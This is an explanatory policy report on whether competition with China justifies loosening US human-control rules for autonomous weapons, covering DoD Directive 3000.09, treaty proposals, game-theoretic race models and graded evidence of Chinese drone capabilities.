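# Invoking Chinese Competition to Oppose Human-Control Requirements and Autonomous Weapons Limits

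## What rules and proposals is the argument used against?

An autonomous weapon can pick out a target and attack it without a person approving that attack. Armed forces have had limited versions for decades, such as the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and destroys enemy radars by itself. Better sensors and machine learning have since widened what such weapons might do, and governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about how closely people must stay involved. In the United States, a recurring objection to proposed limits is that China is building these weapons, so the United States will fall behind if it holds back. Officials, advisers and weapons companies have all made some form of this argument. *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that senior defence officials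 have made it without naming China, stating that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

People have used the argument against a Pentagon policy called DoD Directive 3000.09, a proposed United Nations treaty, and the requirement to test weapons under realistic conditions before troops rely on them. These differ in legal force. The directive is an internal order, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A treaty would bind every state that joined it. Part of the testing requirement is federal law, which only Congress can repeal.

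### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, no other country had published such a detailed policy. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January of that year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank study, reports that President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand, and it does not apply to the CIA or the police.

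Its categories depend on who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". (To engage a target is to use force against it.) A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot, and steer itself over the last stretch. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft and then leaves alone is semi-autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that its operator can step in and stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

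The 2012 directive left "specific target group" undefined, so an operator might have "selected" every tank of a certain model, sent a weapon to find them, and called it semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 text, a specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the 2012 directive, reviewed the new version line by line and called this its most significant clarification (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

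Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement beforehand, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the weapon. With the human out of the loop, no one approves engagements or supervises the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) traces much of the public confusion to people using the loop terms and the Pentagon's categories interchangeably.

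The directive imposes a design standard, a testing requirement and a review. The most common mistake about it is to think that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop that the policy is meant to ensure the department can build and field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Critics also read the policy as permissive. Human Rights Watch objects to it largely because it allows even weapons that target people, provided senior officials approve. People who argue that the directive keeps the United States out of a field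 that China has entered are therefore objecting to a ban it does not contain.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The design standard requires that semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon has deliberately left the appropriate level undefined. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, and even the function within a single weapon. Human judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it in advance by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon whose behaviour the commander understands, and the weapon may then attack without further human approval.

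The standard does set some firm requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or go back to the operator for input. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre takes the added limit on area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without geographic limits. The standard also requires training for operators, a display they can readily understand, and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

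Human Rights Watch complains that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. The first criticism is fair, but for at least some weapons the directive does name the officials who must be satisfied.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of officials from across the department does the preparatory work but does not make the decisions.

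At the first stage, the reviewers check that the weapon's design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second stage, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. The lawyers must also have completed a full review. An approved weapon goes through both stages again if developers substantially change its algorithms, mission, environment or targets.

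Four classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
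- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that fire at equipment (missiles, aircraft, vehicles), not at people. They cover situations where pausing for human approval would do the most harm. A ship facing thirty missiles at once can let its weapons fire by themselves, and the programme doesn't have to go to an under secretary first. The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The 2012 exemption covered only crewed platforms and installations, which in Scharre's reading kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new text also allows defence by weapons located elsewhere on a network. It adds an exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Exempt weapons must still meet the design standard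 and pass their tests.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the three reviewers were to request the waiver jointly, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it. The waiver clause also no longer makes an exception for the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry one out. Scharre describes the provision as in effect an escape clause from the whole approval process. A waiver does not lift the directive's general rules on testing and human judgment. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

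It is hard to establish how much the review has slowed programmes down, and there is almost no public evidence that it delayed or stopped one in the directive's first decade. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 the department told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

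### Three weapons in the flow chart

Under the flow chart in the 2023 text, a weapon needs review by senior officials unless it meets at least one of four conditions: it is only semi-autonomous, or close enough to a weapon that already has approval; it is an operator-supervised defence of people and crewed platforms against fast or massed attack; it is an operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles; or it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. A weapon that meets any of these goes through ordinary acquisition.

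A destroyer's gun might track incoming missiles and fire at them by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The Pentagon defines this as an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets. The gun is exempt from senior review, however, because it has a human supervisor, shoots at missiles, and defends a crewed ship. The exemption would no longer apply if the navy wanted the same gun to select people as targets.

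Another case is a drone that chases down a tank after its operator sees it on a screen and selects it. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target even when the radio link failed. At that point nobody controls the drone or can call it back. It still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the tank, so it does not need the review either.

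If the drone is instead told to fly to a valley, search it for an hour, and attack any tank of a particular model, the drone selects the targets, because the operator has named a type of target and not a specific target group. The drone is not defending anything, and its warhead is lethal, so all four answers are no. It therefore needs approval before development and again before fielding. If the officials approve, American forces may use it to destroy tanks that no person has individually chosen.

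The two drones could be the same aircraft with different software settings. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly run a whole mission alone, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Under the directive, a weapon with an autonomous mode does not qualify as semi-autonomous, however seldom its crews use that mode. Just Security imagines a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The 2023 text does not settle whether a swarm that then hunts the tanks down one by one is still attacking the group the commander selected.

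### A binding instrument at the United Nations

A "legally binding instrument" is diplomats' term for a treaty or a protocol to one. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have proposed one that would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and require states to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", though states have not agreed on its meaning either. The United States has opposed negotiating such a treaty and prefers voluntary commitments. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, and since 2017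 in a formal group of government experts. These talks have so far produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that one participating state can hold up a draft that all the others support. States that want a treaty can negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, but the objectors are then free to stay out.

### Operational testing

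Operational testing means trying out a weapon under realistic combat conditions, with the kind of troops who will use it. The developer's own tests check whether the weapon meets its specifications. A missile can hit every target on a contractor's range and still fail when a tired crew fires it through jamming. Under federal law, a major weapon must complete its initial operational tests before it can move from low-rate to full-rate production. A Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plans for major programmes and for others it chooses to oversee. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff in 2025. Directive 3000.09 goes further than the statute by requiring realistic operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the Pentagon buys it. That includes cheap drones bought through programmes far too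 small to count as major.

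## What does the argument from Chinese competition have to establish?

The argument from Chinese competition, or race argument for short, has five premises.

1. China has, or soon will have, weapons that select and engage targets without human approval.
2. These weapons give a real military advantage.
3. The rule in question stops the United States from matching them, or slows it down.
4. China would not observe an equivalent limit.
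5. The United States would lose more by falling behind than it gains from whatever the rule protects.

The first premise is too broad. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of these are ships' defensive guns, which the directive already exempts from senior review, so Chinese guns of the same kind are no reason to change it. The premise has to be about weapons that search an area and choose what to attack there.

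*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes a detailed case for the second premise. In a war over Taiwan, China would jam the radio links between American drones and their operators, and a drone that has lost its link must either choose targets itself or give up the mission. The study concludes that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island. It also judges that these weapons won't be ready for at least five years, and that American leaders probably wouldn't use them against a blockade, which it considers China's most likely strategy. This case rests on Chinese jamming and the size of China's forces, so it would be just as strong if China had no autonomous weapons. Someone could therefore oppose a limit on grounds of military need without mentioning a race.

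The fifth premise requires a comparison, and people disagree about both sides of it. A March 2018 US government paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a limit protects civilians less than its supporters hope. But a limit may also have military and diplomatic value. Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) argues that Washington can gain an edge over Beijing by leading on norms for military AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to adopt military AI faster while keeping it under human control.

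### Which premises each target needs

An attack on Directive 3000.09 depends on premise 3. The directive binds only American forces, and whether China would accept a similar rule doesn't affect whether this one slows the Pentagon down. Critics have to show that the review or the design standard has kept, or will keep, a useful weapon from American troops. They also have to say what repeal would change. Horowitz points out that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance based on the laws of war governs a commander's decision to use force. Repealing the directive would leave that guidance in place.

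Premise 3 is easy to establish against a treaty, since a ban does stop a state that obeys it. Premise 4 is harder. China might refuse to join, or join and cheat. If China openly refused, the United States could refuse too, or insist that the treaty take effect only once China has ratified it. Secret cheating is more dangerous, because the United States would be complying with the treaty while China was not.

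Cheating would also be hard to detect. A weapon's autonomy depends on its software, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that inspectors would need to examine that software, but no state wants to show its targeting code to an enemy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which favours arms control, accepts that limits may add little security without credible verification. Both papers support the claim that the United States might not know whether China was complying. This claim is weaker than premise 4, that China would not comply.

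An argument for cutting tests doesn't need premise 4 either. It doesn't even need premise 1, since China could be dangerous with large numbers of remotely piloted drones. But it does need a claim missing from the list, that weapons which skip some of their tests will work well enough in combat. If they don't, cutting tests only gets faulty weapons to the troops sooner. Horowitz says that unreliable or unsafe weapons by definition don't work well, which gives commanders a strong reason to want them tested, though this doesn't settle how much testing is enough.

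### A limit as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to keep a limit on autonomous weapons or drop it, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the United States. China's payoffs mirror these.

| | China keeps the limit | China drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps the limit | 4 | 0 |
| United States drops the limit | 3 | 2 |

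Let *p* be the probability that China keeps the limit. On average, keeping it is worth 4*p* to the United States, and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping it is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. American officials should keep the limit if they think China is 80% likely to comply, but drop it if they think the chance is 50%, even though they would prefer that both sides kept it.

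This game is a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but go hungry if one of them runs off after a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain how states that only want to be safe can end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

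Raising the 3 to 5 means that the United States would rather be the only side with the weapons than have both sides hold back. Dropping the limit is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so the United States should drop the limit whatever China does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which China reasons the same way and each side gets 2 when both could have had 4.

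So people who agree on every fact about Chinese weapons can still disagree about the limit, because they differ on whether a one-sided lead is worth more than mutual restraint. Some authors build the answer into their description of the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents limits on lethal autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a side that races ahead alone gains a decisive advantage in the air and mutual limits bring only rough parity. It classes the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side does best when both cooperate. A rule on testing or human judgment could fit either description.

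*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a Prisoner's Dilemma from a formula that defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Under this definition, a state becomes less secure if it pauses and its rival doesn't. But the formula has no term for a weapon that attacks the wrong target or starts a war by accident. The paper also concludes that rivals will cut safety to a minimum, which assumes that safety work slows progress. Whether weapons testing does so is part of the dispute.

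Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the opposite conclusion about a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. They accept the assumptions of those who want to race and argue that these make racing self-defeating, because the race could provoke a war or produce a system that nobody controls. Both sides would then prefer mutual restraint, as in the Stag Hunt. Their reasoning applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because a country that won a race to build autonomous drones would probably survive, although a malfunctioning drone could make a crisis worse.

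How confident the United States must be that China will keep the limit depends on two possible losses: what the United States loses by keeping the limit when China drops it (here 2), and what it loses by dropping the limit when China keeps it (here 1). The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. If keeping the limit alone would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 92%. Jervis thought that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Premise 2 matters so much because the larger the military advantage, the surer the United States has to be that China will comply.

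An open race could also go badly for the United States. If the race is worth 1 to the United States instead of 2, the threshold falls to 1/2. The Belfer Center expects an arms race in autonomous weapons could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity, lower costs and a strong commercial drone industry. In this game, those advantages give the United States a reason to want a mutual limit, although people often cite China's factories as grounds for hurrying.

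Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would. Someone who compares only a one-sided American limit with an all-out race makes the same mistake by leaving out limits on both sides, the outcome worth 4 in the table.

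### Repetition, inspection and doubt

States rarely make such a choice only once, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each side keeps the limit until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. The side that drops it first gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Keeping the limit gives a higher expected total if the chance of another round after each one is above 1/3.

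This works only if each side notices when the other has dropped the limit. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that whether states cooperate depends partly on whether they can tell cooperation from defection. Jervis adds that inspections can give early warning, and that states can divide a large agreement into small steps so that a single breach does little harm. Both are harder to do when the limit is on software.

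*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, two states are slightly unsure whether they are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets its own imperfect reading of the situation. A state with a very bad reading is certain that it faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it drops the limit. A state with a slightly better reading knows that its rival's reading is about as likely to be worse as better, so it can be only about 50% confident that the rival will keep the limit. With the payoffs in the table, it needs to be 67% confident, so it drops the limit too. The same reasoning applies to each slightly better reading, until no reading is good enough for a state to keep the limit. In many versions of the model, letting the two states talk first doesn't help.

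Premise 4 could therefore be true even if China's leaders were honest and wanted only to be safe. But the model lets each state decide only once and includes no inspections, so it leaves out the remedies that Jervis relied on.

Testing can be more or less thorough, so a choice between keeping and dropping a limit represents it poorly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

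In the model, two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. With enmity at 1, each chooses a precaution level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With enmity at 1/2, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. If enmity is 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 67%, so better intelligence about a rival can make a race more dangerous. The model fits weapons imperfectly. It assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that cutting precautions always helps a team win, but an army that fields a drone first still has to fight with it, and is worse off if the drone is unreliable.

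### What "China is ahead" can mean

The claim that China is ahead can mean at least four things:

- China has more drones, or can build them faster.
- Chinese drones are better at autonomous navigation, such as flying in formation or finding their way without a pilot or satellite signals.
- Chinese weapons are better at selecting and engaging targets without human approval.
- China has looser rules on human control.

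Only a Chinese lead in selecting and engaging targets supports premise 1 directly. Jacob Stokes told a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) that you can tell little about how far a drone can act by itself from the fact that it has no crew. If China has more drones, the United States may need more factories, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't limit how many drones the Pentagon can buy. Better navigation doesn't require a looser rule either, because a semi-autonomous drone can already fly itself to the battlefield.

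Looser rules are evidence of what a government would allow, but a government can allow weapons its engineers can't yet build. Stokes described China's official policy on autonomous weapons as ambiguous. Even a clearly permissive policy wouldn't prove premise 4, because a state might accept a stricter rule if its rival accepted the same one.

Careful analysts can also shift between meanings of "autonomous". CSIS says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a weapon that plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. Later in the same study, CSIS says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something weaker than end-to-end autonomy.

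### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a country has a particular capability comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Combat use or observed fielding.** Outsiders have seen the weapon do the thing in war, or have seen ordinary units equipped to do it.
2. **A checkable test.** Outsiders can examine the conditions and results of a trial.
3. **A display or official statement.** A government or company has shown the weapon at a parade or exhibition, or has described what it can do.
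4. **Inference.** Analysts reason from doctrine, research papers, patents, budgets or what they expect of a rival.

A capability counts as demonstrated if the evidence for it earns one of the top two grades, and as assumed, however plausible, if the evidence earns one of the bottom two. Each grade applies to a specific claim about a weapon, not to the weapon as a whole. For example, a video of a drone destroying a truck is strong evidence that the drone can hit trucks, but it may be no evidence that the drone chose that truck, because a hit looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target.

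### Acting before proof arrives

The best reply from those who make the race argument is that military planners can't wait for the top two grades. Weapons take years to develop, and the first clear proof of a Chinese capability might come on the first day of a war. Stokes found little public evidence that China had fielded military AI, but also warned that Chinese secrecy could lead to a strategic surprise. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates.

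American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Jervis argues more generally that a state can wait for clearer evidence if a surprise would not destroy it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead is most likely to be decisive if it comes from a sudden leap, since rivals can keep up with gradual improvement. The case for acting early is therefore strongest if autonomous targeting could change the military balance over Taiwan faster than the United States could respond.

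Planners are right to act on inference, but their actions still have to fit the evidence. Weak evidence can justify research, prototypes, better jamming and defences against drones, none of which requires the Pentagon to abandon its rules. CSIS recommends that American forces start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises. To justify loosening the directive, officials would also have to show that it hinders that work. Chinese planners, who can't inspect American software either, have the same reason to prepare for the worst.

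## What has China shown it can do with autonomous weapons?

China has shown it can build many types of armed drones, launch them in groups and sell them abroad. Its engineers are also developing software to find and track targets. But no public evidence in the top two grades shows a Chinese weapon selecting and attacking targets on its own, except for ships' defensive guns and an old kind of drone that attacks radars.

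### The Pentagon's assessment

The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025). According to the report, Chinese companies had advertised several uncrewed military systems, still in development, that supposedly used AI to navigate and to coordinate with one another. People generally still had to program fixed targets into these systems, pilot them remotely, or "provide extensive inputs". A drone with a fixed target programmed in is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even if it uses AI to navigate, because the operator has selected the target, as with a cruise missile.

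This judgement is more credible because the Pentagon is alarmed about China elsewhere in the same document, where it says China is speeding up its work on military AI and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon also wants Congress to pay for new weapons, so it has little reason to play down Chinese ones. However, the assessment mostly covers 2024, and the word "generally" allows exceptions.

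Newer evidence comes mainly from parades, state media, procurement notices and the biennial Zhuhai air show in southern China. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026), a preview of the December 2026 show, calls it the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, particularly export models. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) think the event is more about strategic signalling than closing big deals. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) similarly describes an effort to show strength to Chinese citizens and foreign governments, and to promote exports. These aims give exhibitors an incentive to overstate how autonomous their drones are.

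### Swarms and motherships

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another in flight. China's Atlas swarm system consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese state television's military channel broadcast the first demonstration of the whole process on 25 March 2026. A still from the broadcast shows the launcher opening and drones flying out.

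The broadcast is reasonable evidence that China can launch a group of drones from a truck, but poor evidence of how autonomous the drones are, because state television chose what to show. Outsiders can't tell what instructions the operators gave beforehand, whether a person picked the targets, or how many attempts failed.

The research institute of CETC, the state-owned electronics group behind Atlas, made a similar point in September 2026, writing that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people but may not be effective in combat. It wants people to judge swarms on qualities such as how well they survive, understand their surroundings and plan. It described China as still moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to large-scale use.

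Coordinated flight is weak evidence that drones can choose targets, since civilian light shows fly thousands of drones at once and none of them chooses anything. The same caution applies to Hongshan, a control system from a subsidiary of China's state space conglomerate. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the original version demonstrated coordinated swarm flights at the 2024 show. The makers say the new version can link drones, ground vehicles and boats, use AI to carry out several tasks at once, and help fight off enemy drones. They also advertise a "closed loop" of operations that starts with combining reconnaissance data, but a closed loop can still include a person who approves each attack, and the phrase doesn't establish whether this one does.

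A drone mothership carries smaller drones towards the battlefield and releases them, which saves their batteries for the attack. The best-known example is the Jiu Tian, a large Chinese drone. The Department of Defense noted that the 2024 Zhuhai show featured aircraft with payload modules for air-launched swarms, as well as truck-mounted launch pods. It judged that the AI features of these and similar exhibits were either aspirations, such as advanced swarm manoeuvres, or modest existing tools for narrow tasks. A mothership would matter a good deal in a war over Taiwan even if people piloted every drone it released, because it extends the drones' range regardless of who chooses their targets.

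Some evidence suggests that the PLA wants more than this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes one for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A small crew could not steer 80 aircraft by hand, so software would have to do most of the flying. The software might also choose the targets, but the request is for a means of control, and a commander could use it to assign every target.

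The most direct sign of interest in removing people from battlefield decisions comes from academic research. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in *The Diplomat* about research by people with links to the PLA into lethal drone swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in Taiwan. The swarms would make battlefield decisions and strike with minimal human oversight. The race argument is about this kind of weapon, but so far the only evidence for it is research, which is the lowest grade of evidence. Cities are also a hard place to start because they are full of civilians, and walls block radio signals and cameras.

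### Combat aircraft and vessels

Uncrewed machines were the main attraction at China's military parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists robotic land vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and "autonomous combat aircraft" meant to accompany piloted jets, often called loyal wingmen. "Autonomous" may mean only that there is no pilot on board. A parade can show that an aircraft or a full-size model of one exists, but not how the aircraft behaves in the air or picks a target.

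At least one Chinese design seems to keep a person nearby to direct the drones. The 2024 Zhuhai air show included a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control loyal wingman drones. The second seat presumably lets someone direct them while the pilot flies. The Department of Defense listed AI for loyal wingmen among the exhibitors' claims about the future. It expects China's next generation of fighters, which could guide uncrewed aircraft in combat, to be in service by 2035.

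Large reconnaissance drones are further along. In December 2024, observers saw a WZ-9 Divine Eagle, one of China's biggest drones, flying intermittently from an airbase in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon judged it semi-operational. That is evidence of the top grade, but for surveillance. In August 2026, state television showed the GJ-3A, a new armed drone, alongside two reconnaissance drones. According to *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026), the footage shows the three drones supplying intelligence to the army, navy and missile force, and the GJ-3A taking over from the others to keep tracking a target. The footage therefore presents the GJ-3A as part of a network that sends information back to people.

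Zhao reports that the makers of two more combat drones planned to bring "full-scale operational units" of the CH-7 and CH-9 to Zhuhai in December 2026. An operational aircraft is better evidence than a model because it suggests that China can build and fly the drone, but it isn't evidence that the drone can choose what to attack.

A video from China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) comes closer to showing an attack, with drones from the PLA's ground forces scouting and then striking an uncrewed boat. The one-sentence caption doesn't mention autonomy or who picked out the boat. If an operator did, any armed drone from the past twenty years could have done the same.

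The public evidence on uncrewed vessels is thinner. Underwater drones appeared at the 2025 parade. Earlier that year, Chinese researchers claimed to have built a drone, the Feyi, that a submarine can launch and recover and that can move repeatedly between sea and air. The Pentagon repeated the claim but attributed it to the researchers. In December 2024, China launched the first Type 076, an assault ship that has an electromagnetic catapult and will probably carry drones. The ship clearly exists, but it will work as well for remotely piloted drones as for autonomous ones.

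### Armed ground robots

Some of the most widely shared images of Chinese military technology show four-legged robots with guns on their backs. *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, confirmed that state media had published images of armed robot dogs in military drills. The robots came from Unitree, a Chinese company that also sells them to civilians. The images show that the PLA has tried out the robots, but not that the robots can aim and fire on their own, because a soldier outside the frame could be doing both by remote control.

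In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout for threats in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. People have long used robots to clear explosives, and that task doesn't involve attacking anyone.

In February 2025, the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can reportedly drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour on combat-support missions. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of what Chinese AI could do for the armed forces. Driving across rough country at that speed is a technical achievement if the vehicle can do it reliably, but a vehicle can drive itself without choosing targets. AsiaOne reported that "robot soldiers" would be on show at Zhuhai in December 2026, and the same questions about reliability and choosing targets apply to them.

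### Loitering munitions and target recognition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. China has one that selects its own targets, the Harpy, which Israel sold it in the 1990s. The Harpy follows radar signals, which are easy to recognise and rarely come from anything civilian. Finding a tank by its appearance is much harder, because crews hide tanks under nets and trees, and tanks can look like other vehicles from above.

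The 2024 Zhuhai show included a newer loitering munition, the CM-502X. The Pentagon lists it among China's new missiles and describes it as suitable for several domains, such as land and sea. Its appearance there is evidence that China has designed such a weapon, but whether it can find its own targets depends on its software.

China is working on that software. CNAS testimony to Congress (2024) cited an analysis of 343 PLA equipment contracts in which automated target recognition was one of seven main areas of AI investment. Reuters later found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Probasco and colleagues read PLA requests that included software to help missiles tell a target from its background, improve how torpedoes home in on submarines, and spot camouflaged soldiers.

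American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a time, engage, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were about finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were about assessing damage. Software can do these steps and leave a person to decide whether to attack, and the American military uses AI for some of them too.

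These requests don't rule out PLA interest in automating the other two steps. Probasco and colleagues largely set aside requests about robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover separately and which are the most likely to include a drone that engages targets itself. They had no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons, so the PLA must be buying those in some other way. The requests they read mostly had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Outsiders can't check the documents, because they are no longer online and the researchers chose not to cite them individually.

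An engineer can turn a drone that recognises tanks and steers towards them into an autonomous weapon by removing the requirement for human approval before it attacks. That makes the Chinese research more worrying than its grade suggests. But the hard part is making the recognition reliable against an enemy trying to fool it, and procurement notices don't show how far anyone has got with that.

### DeepSeek and other language models

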